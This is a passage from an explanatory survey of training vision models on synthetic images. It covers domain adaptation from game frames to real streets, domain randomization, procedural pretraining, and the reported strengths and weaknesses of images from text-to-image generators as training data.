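- **The divergence d** compares how often two classifiers of the same type disagree in the game and on real streets. Half of d is the largest such difference over all pairs. For example, one classifier might look for smooth grey surfaces and another for the area between the kerbs. If they disagree on 2% of game patches but on 15% of real ones, because real roads have cobbles and puddles, then ½d is at least 0.13.
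- **The joint error λ** is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier of this type can reach. If the game's labels count kerbs as road and the real labels count them as pavement, no classifier can be right about both. Suppose the best one gets 1% wrong in the game and 3% wrong on real streets, so λ is 0.04.

If no other pair of classifiers differs by more than that pair, the error on real streets is at most 4% + 13% + 4% = 21%.

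The proof compares h with the best joint classifier h\*. On real streets, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement there exceeds their disagreement in the game by at most ½d, and in the game they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these pieces gives the bound. (With a finite sample of images there is a further term, which shrinks as the sample grows.)

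The bound is a worst case, so the real error in the example could be anywhere up to 21%. Calculating λ also requires labels from real streets, which are what the user lacks. The divergence can be estimated without labels, but the estimate is often useless for images. A simple version trains a classifier to tell the two sources apart and computes

d ≈ 2 · (1 − share of game images mistaken for real − share of real images mistaken for game).

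If the classifier mistakes rendered images for real ones 5% of the time, and real for rendered equally often, d is 1.8 and the bound allows an error above 90%. Modern networks easily distinguish game frames from photographs. In *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025) plotted DINOv2's features for several driving datasets and found that the rendered and real ones were clearly separate. Yet segmentation networks built on DINOv2 transfer well, as the scores below show. The rendered and real images evidently differ mostly along feature directions that segmentation does not need.

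The bound is more useful as a guide to what developers can change. They can make rendered images more like photographs, use unlabelled photographs to align the features of the two kinds of image, or restrict the network to features that are similar in both. Each change can also raise another term in the bound. For instance, if the features are identical for every image, the divergence is zero, but a classifier can't use them to tell classes apart.

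### Domain randomization

An easier alternative to realistic rendering is to vary the rendered images so much that a real photograph looks like one more variation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) introduced this method in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*. They trained a network to locate a simple object on a table, using only simulated pictures. In each picture, they randomized the textures of the objects, table and background, as well as the lighting, camera position and number of distracting objects, so most of the pictures looked nothing like a real room.

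On real camera images, the network located objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on average, which was accurate enough for a robot arm to pick them up. The method varies colours and patterns, such as those of the table, across the training images, so the network can't rely on them and has to learn from shape instead. Accuracy fell when the team used too few textures. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet made little difference once there were enough simulated images.

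The objects had simple shapes and the scene was a single table, so random variation could cover most of what mattered. A city street is harder to randomise because the arrangement of objects matters too. In work on street scenes, "domain randomization" often means changing the colours or style of finished images but not their content. Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025), in *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, point out that many of these methods borrow styles from ImageNet photographs, so the models are not trained on rendered images alone.

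### From a video game to real streets

Training on the game frames, known as GTA5, and testing on Cityscapes has been a standard experiment for years. The score is mean intersection over union, described earlier for crop maps, over 19 classes such as road, fence and bicycle.

Early results were poor. *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (2026) lists a score of 37.1% for a 2017 network trained on the game frames without adaptation. That network scored only 53.8% on roads and 0.1% on trains. Methods that also trained on unlabelled Cityscapes photographs reached 42.4% to 46.5% in 2018 and 2019. They typically trained the segmentation network against a second network, which learned to distinguish the segmentation network's outputs on game frames from those on photographs. This training directly aims to reduce the divergence in the bound.

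Later methods mostly use self-training, in which the network learns from its own most confident answers. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a common form with two copies of the network, a student and a teacher:

1. The student trains on game frames with their exact labels.
2. The teacher labels the real photographs, and only the pixels where its confidence is above 96.8% count.
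3. The student trains on those labels too.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's: new teacher = 0.99 × old teacher + 0.01 × student.

Steps 1 to 4 repeat throughout training. The slow update keeps the teacher's labels stable, though a confident mistake can still reinforce itself.

Self-training methods scored 52.1%, then 57.5%, then 68.3% with DAFormer. DAFormer replaced the older convolutional encoder with a transformer and trained more often on images with rare classes. The score for the train class rose from 1.0% to 65.1% with DAFormer. By 2023 the best of these methods had reached 75.9%. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* raises this to 77.4% using two other pretrained models. One outlines objects in the photographs. The other, DINOv3, supplies a fixed average feature for each class, and the student learns to match its own features to these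 averages.

### Keeping a pretrained encoder mostly frozen

A stricter version of the test allows no Cityscapes photographs in training, not even unlabeled ones. Methods for this version long relied on ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, and progress had almost stopped. In the survey by Schwonberg and Gottschalk, the best method with a ResNet-101 averaged 48.0% over Cityscapes and two other sets of street photographs, less than a point above a method from early 2023.

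Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Stronger, Fewer, & Superior*, froze large pretrained encoders and trained only a segmentation head on each, using the game frames. Frozen DINOv2 scored 63.3% on Cityscapes, while the earlier methods in their comparison scored 43.4% to 47.6%.

They also introduced Rein, a method that leaves the encoder's weights frozen but corrects its features between layers. If fᵢ is the output of layer i, the next layer receives

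fᵢ + Δfᵢ.

To calculate the correction Δfᵢ, Rein compares the features of each image patch with a short list of trainable vectors, called tokens. The patch receives a mixture of corrections, weighted by how well it matches each token, so Rein can change a patch of road and a patch of sky differently. One token carries no correction, and a patch that matches it well stays almost unchanged. Rein trains about 3 million weights alongside the encoder, while full fine-tuning changes about 304 million. The table gives scores on Cityscapes after training on GTA5.

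| Encoder | Frozen | Fully fine-tuned | Rein |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE (fills in hidden patches) | 43.3% | 53.7% | 55.0% |
| CLIP | 53.7% | 51.3% | 57.1% |
| SAM (trained to outline objects) | 57.0% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| EVA02 | 56.5% | 62.1% | 65.3% |
| DINOv2 | 63.3% | 63.7% | 66.4% |

Rein did best with every encoder. Freezing was not always better than full fine-tuning, and for MAE it was much worse. This fits Kumar and colleagues' theory that fine-tuning does harm only if the pretrained features already suit the task. In a later comparison with larger test images, *Rein++* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reported scores of 68.1% for frozen DINOv2, 65.7% for the fully fine-tuned version and 70.7% for an improved Rein.

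### Results in 2025 and 2026

*RecycleLoRA* (2026) scores 73.0%, the highest in these comparisons for training on GTA5 alone. It adds two sets of small trainable matrices to DINOv2. The larger set starts from the least important directions in the pretrained weights and learns quickly. The smaller set starts from the most important directions and learns slowly, to avoid damaging them. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (Bai, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) reaches 71.3% by combining two frozen encoders, CLIP and DINOv2.

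Differences this small mean little when the scores come from different papers. Three papers report scores of 66.4%, 67.5% and 69.2% for the original Rein on the same test, partly because they used different image sizes. That 2.8-point spread is more than twice RecycleLoRA's lead over the previous best method.

The next table lists strong recent results by kind of training data, for models that all start from the large version of DINOv2.

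| Training images | Cityscapes score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GTA5 | 73.0% | *RecycleLoRA* |
| GTA5 and two other rendered sets | 79.7% | Englert and colleagues |
| GTA5 and unlabelled Cityscapes photographs | 79.8% | Englert and Dubbelman |
| Labelled Cityscapes photographs | 85.0% | Englert and Dubbelman |

The last two results come from *VFM-UDA++* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2025). The synthetic-to-real gap is therefore about 12 points when training on GTA5 alone, and adding either more rendered data or unlabelled photographs can reduce it to about 5.

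Part of the remaining gap may come from the labels. Englert and Dubbelman trained a network on labelled photographs from several other street datasets and found that it still did noticeably worse on Cityscapes than one trained on Cityscapes. They suspect that the datasets follow different labelling rules. Such differences would raise λ in the bound, and better rendering could not remove that increase.

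Unlabelled photographs also help less as the rendered data improve. Englert and colleagues found that adding photographs gained 8 points with weaker rendered data but only 2 with stronger data. The photographs still helped in every test that started from rendered images, and they may be a useful safeguard when nobody knows what the rendered scenes leave out.

### More realism, or a closer match

The two other rendered sets in the table are Synthia, with 9,400 images, and UrbanSyn, with 7,539 more realistic ones. For Rein, adding Synthia to GTA5 raised the Cityscapes score from 66.4% to 68.1%, and adding UrbanSyn raised it to 78.4%. There is reason to doubt that realism caused the second increase, because *RecycleLoRA* also reports scores on two other sets of street photographs, BDD100K and Mapillary.

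| Training images | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 | 73.0% | 61.8% | 72.1% |
| GTA5 and Synthia | 73.7% | 61.9% | 72.7% |
| All three | 78.7% | 63.5% | 74.8% |

UrbanSyn added 5 points on Cityscapes but only about 2 on each of the other test sets. The larger gain is more likely to come from a particular resemblance to Cityscapes, perhaps in street layouts, camera position or labelling rules, than from realism alone, which would probably help about equally on every set. The experiments cannot separate the effects of these similarities from that of realism, but they show that a large gain on one set of photographs may not carry over to another.

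### Faces, depth and people

Rendered training images have worked best for tasks where images are hard to label by hand. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues (2021) rendered 100,000 faces by combining a 3D face model with random expressions, skin, hair, clothing and lighting. Networks trained on these images were about as accurate as networks trained on photographs at locating points on real faces and dividing the faces into parts such as nose and lips. The renderer could also label hundreds of points on each face, far more than a person could mark consistently.

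The team did need some real labels to train a small extra network, which converted the predictions to human annotators' conventions before scoring. Annotators mark the edge of a nose, for example, in a different place from the 3D model's labels. This is another labeling mismatch unrelated to how realistic the images look.

In depth estimation, which predicts how far away each pixel is, the labels for real photographs are often wrong because depth sensors fail on glass and mirrors and blur thin objects. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2024) therefore used no real depth labels to train *Depth Anything V2*. They trained a large teacher network on 595,000 rendered images with exact depths, had it label about 62 million real photographs, and trained smaller student networks on those photographs. The teacher's labels passed on the fine detail it had learned from the rendered images, and the photographs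 exposed the students to a wide variety of scenes.

*DAViD*, by Saleh, Aliakbarian and colleagues (2025), uses rendered images to train networks that estimate depth and the direction each surface faces in pictures of people, and that separate the people from the background. Trained on about 300,000 detailed rendered images, the networks were about as accurate as much larger models pretrained on hundreds of millions of photographs, at a fraction of the cost. All three projects concern faces, bodies or geometry, for which good 3D models exist. They are weaker evidence for tasks with thousands of kinds of object, where someone would have to model each one.

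### How much comes from real photographs

The networks behind the street-scene scores above were all trained on photographs as well as rendered images. The early networks started from ImageNet weights, and the recent ones use encoders pretrained on far larger collections of photographs.

In the Rein experiments, which used the same game frames, labels and type of head throughout, scores ranged from 43.3% with frozen MAE, pretrained on ImageNet, to 63.3% with frozen DINOv2. The 20-point difference must therefore come from the encoders. They differ in training method as well as training images, and fine-tuning MAE halves the difference, so the pretraining photographs cannot explain all of it.

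Newer architectures and training methods also account for some of the progress. The survey by Schwonberg and Gottschalk includes a transformer pretrained only on ImageNet that reached 57.4% on Cityscapes, and *LASA* (2026) reached 55.9% with a ResNet-50 guided by an image-text model. Both scores are well above the 48.8% of the best ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-101 in the survey, but far below the best DINOv2 scores.

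DINOv2 may also have an advantage on this test. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team selected web images partly for their similarity to existing datasets, including the Cityscapes training photographs. The encoder therefore trained, without labels, on many pictures chosen because they resembled Cityscapes. This is the kind of domain contamination found in CLIP's training data, and it makes "trained without real street images" a misleading description of the complete system.

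Unlabelled photographs can partly make up for weaker pretraining. Englert and Dubbelman tested different encoders of similar size with the same adaptation method, using several rendered sets and 41,356 unlabelled street photographs. An encoder pretrained on ImageNet's labels scored 72.5% on Cityscapes, and DINOv2 scored 79.1%. The gap was wider on WildDash2, a varied set of street photographs that, unlike Cityscapes, supplied no images for adaptation. There the scores were 58.6% and 68.0%.

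The depth results support the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues tried several pretrained encoders for their teacher model, including smaller versions of DINOv2, but only the largest DINOv2 transferred well from rendered images to photographs.

Englert and colleagues list a score of 83.5% for a DINOv2 network trained without any rendered images, using labels for a sixteenth of the Cityscapes training set (about 186 photographs) and leaving the rest unlabelled. Adding rendered data to the same labels raised the score to 85%, equal to training with every label. On this test, a strong encoder with those few labelled photographs did better than training on all the rendered images without real labels.

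Most plausibly, the network learns mainly the task from rendered images, while most of its ability to handle real photographs comes from the pretrained encoder. Tobin and colleagues' tabletop experiment shows that pretraining on photographs is not always necessary, but its scenes were far simpler than street scenes. A direct test would be to pretrain an encoder only on synthetic images, train it on GTA5 and compare it with DINOv2 on real streets.

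### Choosing an encoder for a robot in simulation

Researchers can also compare encoders in simulation, with less effort, before testing them on a robot. In *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations in Sim and Real Environments?*, Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023) checked whether such comparisons hold on real robots. They tested five pretrained encoders on manipulation and indoor navigation, using three robots and more than 110 hours of real trials.

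Encoders that did better in simulation generally did better on the real robots, and improvements from fine-tuning and from varying the training images also carried over. A navigation system trained in simulation could find its way through a real building it had not trained in to a goal shown in a photograph. The agreement is in how the encoders rank, so it does not show that success rates in simulation predict those on the real robot. With only five encoders, the study also provides little evidence about how well simulation can separate two that are nearly equal.

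### Images made by a formula

Procedural images are an extreme form of synthetic pretraining data. Short programs generate them without photographs, 3D models or human labels, and the images usually show no recognisable objects.

Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*, used fractals. Each fractal comes from a small set of rules for moving a point,

new point = Aᵢ · (old point) + bᵢ,

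where Aᵢ is a 2 × 2 matrix and bᵢ a shift. The program picks one rule at random, moves the point, marks its new position and repeats this many thousands of times. For example, three rules that each move the point halfway towards a different corner of a triangle draw a triangle filled with ever smaller triangular holes. Each set of rules defines a class, and small changes to the numbers give different images of that class. The network learns to name the class, which the program has already recorded.

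A ResNet-50 pretrained on fractals scored about 77% after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The same network scored about 63% without pretraining and 85% with ImageNet pretraining, so fractals gave roughly two thirds of the benefit of ImageNet on that task.

*Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (Baradad, Wulff and colleagues, 2021) compared many kinds of random image as training data. Some consisted of overlapping coloured shapes, some had the same mix of coarse and fine detail as photographs, and others came from image-generating networks with random, untrained weights. Training on images from the untrained networks gave the best features. A linear probe on those features scored about 38% on ImageNet, compared with about 67% after the same self-supervised training on ImageNet photographs. Variety and some of the structure of natural images mattered more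 than looking realistic. *Procedural Image Programs for Representation Learning* (Baradad, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used 21,000 short graphics programs to generate training images and reduced the gap to pretraining on real images by 38%.

In *Replacing Labeled Real-Image Datasets with Auto-Generated Contours* (2022), Kataoka, Hayamizu and colleagues pretrained a vision transformer on procedural images and fine-tuned it on ImageNet. It reached 82.7% accuracy, slightly above the 81.8% of the same network pretrained on a larger ImageNet collection with 21,000 classes. But both networks were fine-tuned on 1.28 million labelled photographs, enough to make up for much of what pretraining had left out. The result shows that procedural pretraining can be a good starting point for further training, but not that its features would work equally well when frozen.

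*Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data* (2025), by Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues, tests frozen features more directly. The team trained an encoder only on procedural images, then classified each photograph by looking up the stored, labelled photographs with the most similar features. On ImageNet, this came within 10% of an encoder trained on Places, a large set of scene photographs, and it did better on birds and flowers. Places is a weak baseline for birds and flowers, because it was collected for recognizing scenes such as kitchens and beaches. The team traced much of the remaining gap to objects with several distinct parts. The procedural encoder tends to give the parts of one object dissimilar features, so a search that starts from one part can return the wrong kind of object.

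## Training on images from text-to-image models

Text-to-image models can generate recognisable objects, which procedural images rarely contain, without the 3D models that graphics engines need for everything they show. Given a prompt such as "a photo of a golden retriever", they produce a matching picture, so the user gets a training image and its label together. Stable Diffusion, a strong model of this kind, became freely available in 2022, and researchers soon began testing whether its pictures could replace photographs as training data.

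### How the generators work

Stable Diffusion and most of its successors are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove a little at a time, usually over a few dozen steps, until a picture remains. Different starting noise gives different pictures for the same prompt. To save computation, the models work on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

At each step, the network usually makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without it. It then combines them:

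prediction used = (without prompt) + w · (with prompt − without prompt).

The guidance scale is w. Suppose the network predicts 0.4 for one value in the image without the prompt and 0.6 with it. At w = 1 it uses 0.6, and people call this setting "unguided" although the prompt still applies. At Stable Diffusion's default of 7.5 it uses 1.9. Strong guidance exaggerates whatever the prompt changes, so the images match the prompt better and look cleaner, but they also become more alike.

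### Synthetic copies of ImageNet

In *Fake it till you make it* (unrelated to the face-rendering study of the same name), Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022) tested how far images from Stable Diffusion could replace ImageNet's photographs. They generated as many images of each class as ImageNet has, trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on these images, and tested it on real photographs. Most of their experiments used 100 of the 1,000 classes.

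ImageNet class names alone made poor prompts. "Papillon" produced butterflies, although in ImageNet it is a breed of dog, and "pirate ship" tended to produce cartoons. Adding a dictionary definition corrected many of these mistakes. Lowering the guidance scale from 7.5 to 2 helped more.

| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100 classes** | | | | | |
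| Photographs | 87.4% | 82.5% | 39.1% | 58.4% | 25.6% |
| Generated, class name, guidance 7.5 | 43.1% | 45.4% | 29.9% | 51.7% | 8.8% |
| Generated, class name, guidance 2 | 63.5% | 62.7% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 13.7% |
| Generated, name and definition, guidance 2 | 64.8% | 65.0% | 33.8% | 51.4% | 14.0% |
| The same, 50 times as many images | 73.3% | 72.3% | 42.0% | 59.4% | 17.1% |
| **1,000 classes** | | | | | |
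| Photographs | 76.1% | 71.1% | 24.1% | 36.2% | 0.0% |
| Generated, name and definition, guidance 2 | 42.9% | 43.0% | 16.6% | 26.3% | 3.6% |

With 100 classes, some of the generated sets beat photographs on sketches and other renditions. The likely reason is exposure, as with CLIP. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION, which contains many drawings, and some of its output for a bare class name is drawn too. Adding the definition made the training pictures more photographic, and accuracy on ImageNet-R fell by 13 points while accuracy on ordinary photographs rose slightly. With 1,000 classes the advantage disappeared. (The 0.0% on ImageNet-A is an artefact of how that set was selected.)

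The models trained on generated images were almost as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet. This small drop doesn't by itself show that they are robust because, like the zero-shot models that Miller and colleagues tested, they had no special advantage on ImageNet to lose.

The features learned from generated images were much better than the classifiers. Sariyildiz and colleagues froze the encoders and trained new linear classifiers on real images from ten other datasets. The encoder trained on the generated 1,000-class set averaged 68.4% accuracy, compared with 65.7% for a ResNet-50 trained on photographs and 66.5% for one trained with a stronger recipe. On ImageNet, their best encoder trained only on generated images reached 70.4% with a new linear classifier trained on real ImageNet photographs, compared with 42.9% with a classifier trained on generated images.

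### Several pictures from one caption

If generated images are better for learning features than for learning classes, a self-supervised method might suit them. In *StableRep*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2023) generated an image for each caption in public collections of image-text pairs, then trained encoders on either the generated images or the original photographs. With SimCLR, which learns to match two altered views of the same image, the encoder trained on generated images scored 62.0% on an ImageNet linear probe, and the one trained on photographs scored 60.4%. Of the four other self-supervised methods tested, two also did better with generated images, one did about equally well and one did slightly worse.

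A generator can also produce many pictures for the same caption, which nobody could collect in quantity from the web. StableRep uses this by treating all the pictures from one caption as matches. For an image with features a and a batch of other images with features b₁ to b_K, the network's estimate of how likely each is to be a match is

qᵢ = exp(a · bᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(a · bⱼ / τ),

where τ is a constant. The target pᵢ is 1 divided by the number of true matches if image i came from the same caption, and 0 otherwise. The loss is

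loss = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ.

Suppose two images in the batch share the caption, so each has p = 0.5. If the network gives each of them q = 0.4, the loss is 0.92. If it gives 0.79 to one and 0.01 to the other, the loss is 2.42, although the total is still 0.8. To keep the loss low, the network has to recognise what all the images that share a caption have in common, even when their layouts and colours differ.

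| Training images and method | ImageNet probe, CC12M captions | ImageNet probe, RedCaps captions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, SimCLR | 61.5% | 61.8% |
| Photographs, CLIP | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| Generated, SimCLR | 63.7% | 62.8% |
| Generated, CLIP | 67.8% | 69.2% |
| Generated, StableRep | 73.5% | 74.5% |

StableRep, trained on images generated from captions, beat CLIP trained on the same captions and their original photographs. But StableRep had ten images for each caption, while CLIP had one. CLIP did worse when trained on generated images than on photographs, probably because generated images do not always match their captions. For example, Stable Diffusion often produced a shark with an ordinary head when prompted for a hammerhead shark.

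The best guidance scale depended on the training method. SimCLR did best at about 8, where the pictures are cleaner, and StableRep at 2 or 3, where pictures from the same caption differ more.

Later in 2023, much of the same team introduced SynCLR, which drops the real captions too, in *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2023). A language model generated 150 million captions from a list of concepts, and Stable Diffusion generated four images for each, 600 million in all. SynCLR adds other self-supervised techniques to the StableRep loss, including one that hides patches of the image. The table compares encoders of about the same size, all with linear probes.

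| Encoder | Training images | ImageNet | Average of nine other datasets | Average of six datasets outside the concept list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million real | 80.2% | 85.7% | 78.9% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million real | 83.9% | 89.0% | 76.1% |
| SynCLR | 600 million generated | 80.7% | 89.0% | 77.6% |

These are strong results for an encoder trained without photographs. SynCLR also came within 0.1 points of DINOv2 on a segmentation test. The middle column somewhat overstates how well SynCLR generalises, because the concept list included the class names of eight of those nine datasets and Tian and colleagues sampled some of them more often. On aircraft, one of the favoured subjects, SynCLR scored 81.7% and CLIP 59.5%. The last column is a better test of generality, and SynCLR scored between the other two encoders on it.

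SynCLR's encoders did worse when its captions paired objects with random places, such as a blue whale on a football field, than when GPT-4 chose suitable backgrounds. The generator's training data probably included few such implausible scenes.

### Adding more images

A generator never runs out of pictures, so a large enough synthetic set might eventually catch up with a fixed set of photographs. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, tested this with Stable Diffusion and two Google generators, Imagen and Muse. They found that the test loss L of a classifier falls with the number of training images D roughly as

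L ∝ D^(−k).

A larger k means extra images help more. With k = 0.2, doubling the dataset cuts the loss by 13%, compared with 7% for k = 0.1. The rule held for datasets of 125,000 to about 4 million generated images. Beyond that the gains shrank, possibly because the classifier was too small to use more data.

For classifiers tested on ImageNet, generated images had a clearly smaller k than photographs, even with the best prompts and guidance. For CLIP training, the difference was slight. Fan and colleagues attribute the classifiers' poor results mainly to concepts that the generators cannot depict. Adding more incorrect images of these concepts does not help. Generated images could have a higher k than photographs for classes that the generators depict well, and also when classifiers were tested on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

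The study also compared 54 combinations of generator, prompt and guidance, each with 1.3 million images, to find what makes a generated set useful for training. It defined recognizability as how well an existing ImageNet classifier could identify the images, and diversity as how widely the features of each class were spread. Raising guidance increased recognizability but reduced diversity. The best training sets were fairly high in both, and classifiers trained on sets very low in either performed poorly.

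### Photographs from the generator's own training set

Most of these studies compare generated images with ImageNet or another modest collection of photographs. But the generator learned from billions of images, so part of its apparent advantage may come from that extra data. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) proposed a fairer comparison between training on images of a class generated by Stable Diffusion and training on real images of that class retrieved from Stable Diffusion's own training set.

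Models trained on generated images consistently did worse on real test images than models trained on retrieved photographs, as Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*. Small flaws in the generated images that people would hardly notice were enough to damage the details that separate similar classes.

Comparing generated images with real images retrieved from the generator's training set is the strongest control in the field, because it separates what the generator adds from what it passes on. A generator learns what a papillon looks like from its training images. Its output can repeat or recombine what it learned, but loses some detail. Geng and colleagues suggest that generated images might have unique value if they showed combinations absent from the training set. They also note that retrieval is impossible when the training set is private,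 as it is for many commercial generators.

One apparent exception is SynCLR, whose larger encoder scored 87.9% after fine-tuning on ImageNet, against 87.1% for a public CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, the collection that Stable Diffusion had learned from. The 0.8-point difference does not show that generated images were better than their source, because the two encoders also differ in training method. SynCLR's method is much closer to DINOv2's than to CLIP's, and the comparison did not include an encoder trained with it on retrieved photographs.

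### Newer generators, worse classifiers

Most of the early studies used versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that later generators produce worse training data, even though these generators draw hands, text and complicated scenes far better. The researchers took thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025 and used each to make 500 pictures of each of 200 ImageNet classes, with only the class name as the prompt. They then trained a ResNet-50 on each set of 100,000 pictures and tested it on real photographs and on new pictures from the same generator. A ResNet-50 trained on the same number of real photographs scored 73.0% on the real test photographs.

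| Generator | Year | Real photographs | New pictures from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| SDXL Turbo (fast version) | 2023 | 10.3% | 99.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9% | 94.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
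| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo (fast version) | 2024 | 15.0% | 97.6% |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1% | 97.3% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| FLUX.1-schnell (fast version) | 2024 | 16.1% | 94.4% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The classifier trained on images from the oldest generator performed best, and the one trained on images from the newest performed worst. Generators that scored higher on two standard tests of how well images match their prompts generally produced less useful training images.

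The decline is less steady than the paper's summary suggests. Without the three fast versions, the average is 45.5% for 2022, 30.5% for 2023, 29.6% for 2024 and 17.3% for 2025. It barely falls between 2023 and 2024, and the 2022 average covers only one generator and the 2025 average only two. Still, no later generator matches Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The trend also appeared in object detection and segmentation. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used SAM 3 to outline the objects in the pictures, then trained an object detector on each of five generated sets. Average precision, a score that rewards finding objects and boxing them tightly, was 20.2 after training on photographs, 11.9 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 6.5 with FLUX.1-dev and 3.1 with Qwen-Image. For segmentation, mean intersection over union fell from 75.2% with photographs to 49.3% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 12.6% with Qwen-Image. Both experiments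 reused the pictures from the main experiment, so they did not test the trend on new prompts.

### What is wrong with the pictures

In the table of generators, a classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures recognised 97.9% of new pictures from the same model, so it had learned its training data well, but it recognised only 9.9% of photographs. Classifiers trained on photographs, however, recognised most generated pictures. These results suggest that individual generated pictures tend to be clear examples of their class, but that together they leave out much of what photographs of the class look like.

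#### Density and coverage

Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured this with two quantities from earlier work on generators. Around each real image, draw a neighbourhood in feature space just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. Then

density = (1/k) · (average number of neighbourhoods that a generated image falls into),

coverage = share of the neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated image.

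Suppose there are 100 photographs of dogs, k is 5, and each of 100 generated images falls into all of the neighbourhoods of the same 10 photographs. Density is then 10/5 = 2 and coverage is 10%. If the generated images varied as the photographs do, density would be about 1 and coverage close to 100%.

Accuracy was higher where coverage was high and density low. Many of the worst training sets had high density, meaning their pictures clustered around a few typical examples. Others, including those from SDXL and Sana, were low on both measures, which suggests that their pictures were very unlike the photographs. The sample pictures fit this account, since newer generators tend to put one object in the centre, in sharp focus, against a plain or blurred background.

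#### Texture and fine detail

The generated images have faults besides a lack of variety. To separate texture from structure, the team trained one set of classifiers on depth maps, which keep shapes but remove all colour and texture. A second set used a network that processes only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which are too small to show the shape of anything. The gap between generated and real training images was much narrower for the depth maps than for the patches, so the generators get shapes roughly right but textures wrong.

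Filtering the images gave a similar result. Classifiers trained on only the low frequencies (smooth changes in brightness and colour) did about as well as expected from training on the unfiltered images, while those trained on only the high frequencies (edges and fine detail) did much worse.

The compression that diffusion models use removes some of the fine detail. The team passed real photographs through the compressors and decoders of three generators, without generating new images, and trained on the reconstructed photographs.

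| Training photographs | Ordinary accuracy | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73.0% | 64.5% | 51.6% |
| Through Stable Diffusion 1.5's compressor | 70.5% | 63.1% | 37.6% |
| Through SDXL's compressor | 69.7% | 62.8% | 37.1% |
| Through FLUX's compressor | 70.6% | 63.4% | 37.7% |

When the classifier could use only fine detail, compression alone lowered its score by about 14 points. In ordinary use the drop was no more than 3.3 points, a small part of the 27.5-point gap between photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.5 images. The old and new compressors did about equally well, so compression can't explain why newer generators are worse.

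#### Detailed captions

The team also prompted the generators with detailed captions instead of class names. GPT-4.1-nano wrote the captions, describing each real training photograph in two or three sentences. This raised accuracy, especially for newer generators that had done badly with class names. The captions improved coverage and structure but hardly improved texture. Newer generators also needed many different captions and did worse when several images shared one.

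The newer models can evidently generate varied scenes, but only when the prompt describes them. The remedy requires the photographs that the generated images are meant to replace.

### How much of the loss comes from guidance

Adamkiewicz and colleagues used a guidance scale of 2 for the standard generators, which is low for Stable Diffusion but may not be for newer models. Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues varied the guidance in *Fast and Useful* (October 2026) and found that it accounts for much of the loss in accuracy. They trained a ResNet-50 on 500 generated images for each of 100 ImageNet classes, using simple prompts such as "a close-up photo of a [class name]". Training on the same number of real photographs gave 77.1% accuracy.

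| Generator | Usual guidance | No guidance | Fast version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 30.0% | 49.8% | 18.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 21.1% | 44.9% | 13.9% |
| Z-Image | 17.6% | 45.6% | 14.0% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 23.6% | 45.1% | 17.1% |

Removing guidance added between 20 and 28 points for every generator. It also brought the newer models much closer to the oldest one.

Compared with no guidance, a guidance scale of 2 lowered the score by 0.3 points for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and by 10.3 points for FLUX.2-klein, a model from 2026. Stable Diffusion 2.1 led by 14.7 points at that scale and by 4.7 points without guidance. If guidance affects other new generators as it does FLUX.2-klein, the fixed setting in the earlier study made the decline look steeper than it would have been without guidance.

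Guidance does most of its harm early in generation. With FLUX.2-klein, guiding all 50 steps caused a loss of 21.4 points, guiding only the first 10 caused a loss of 17.5, and guiding only after step 20 caused no loss. Diffusion models set a picture's overall layout in the early steps and fill in the details later, so strong guidance at the start pushes every picture towards similar layouts.

### Distillation, and repairing the first step

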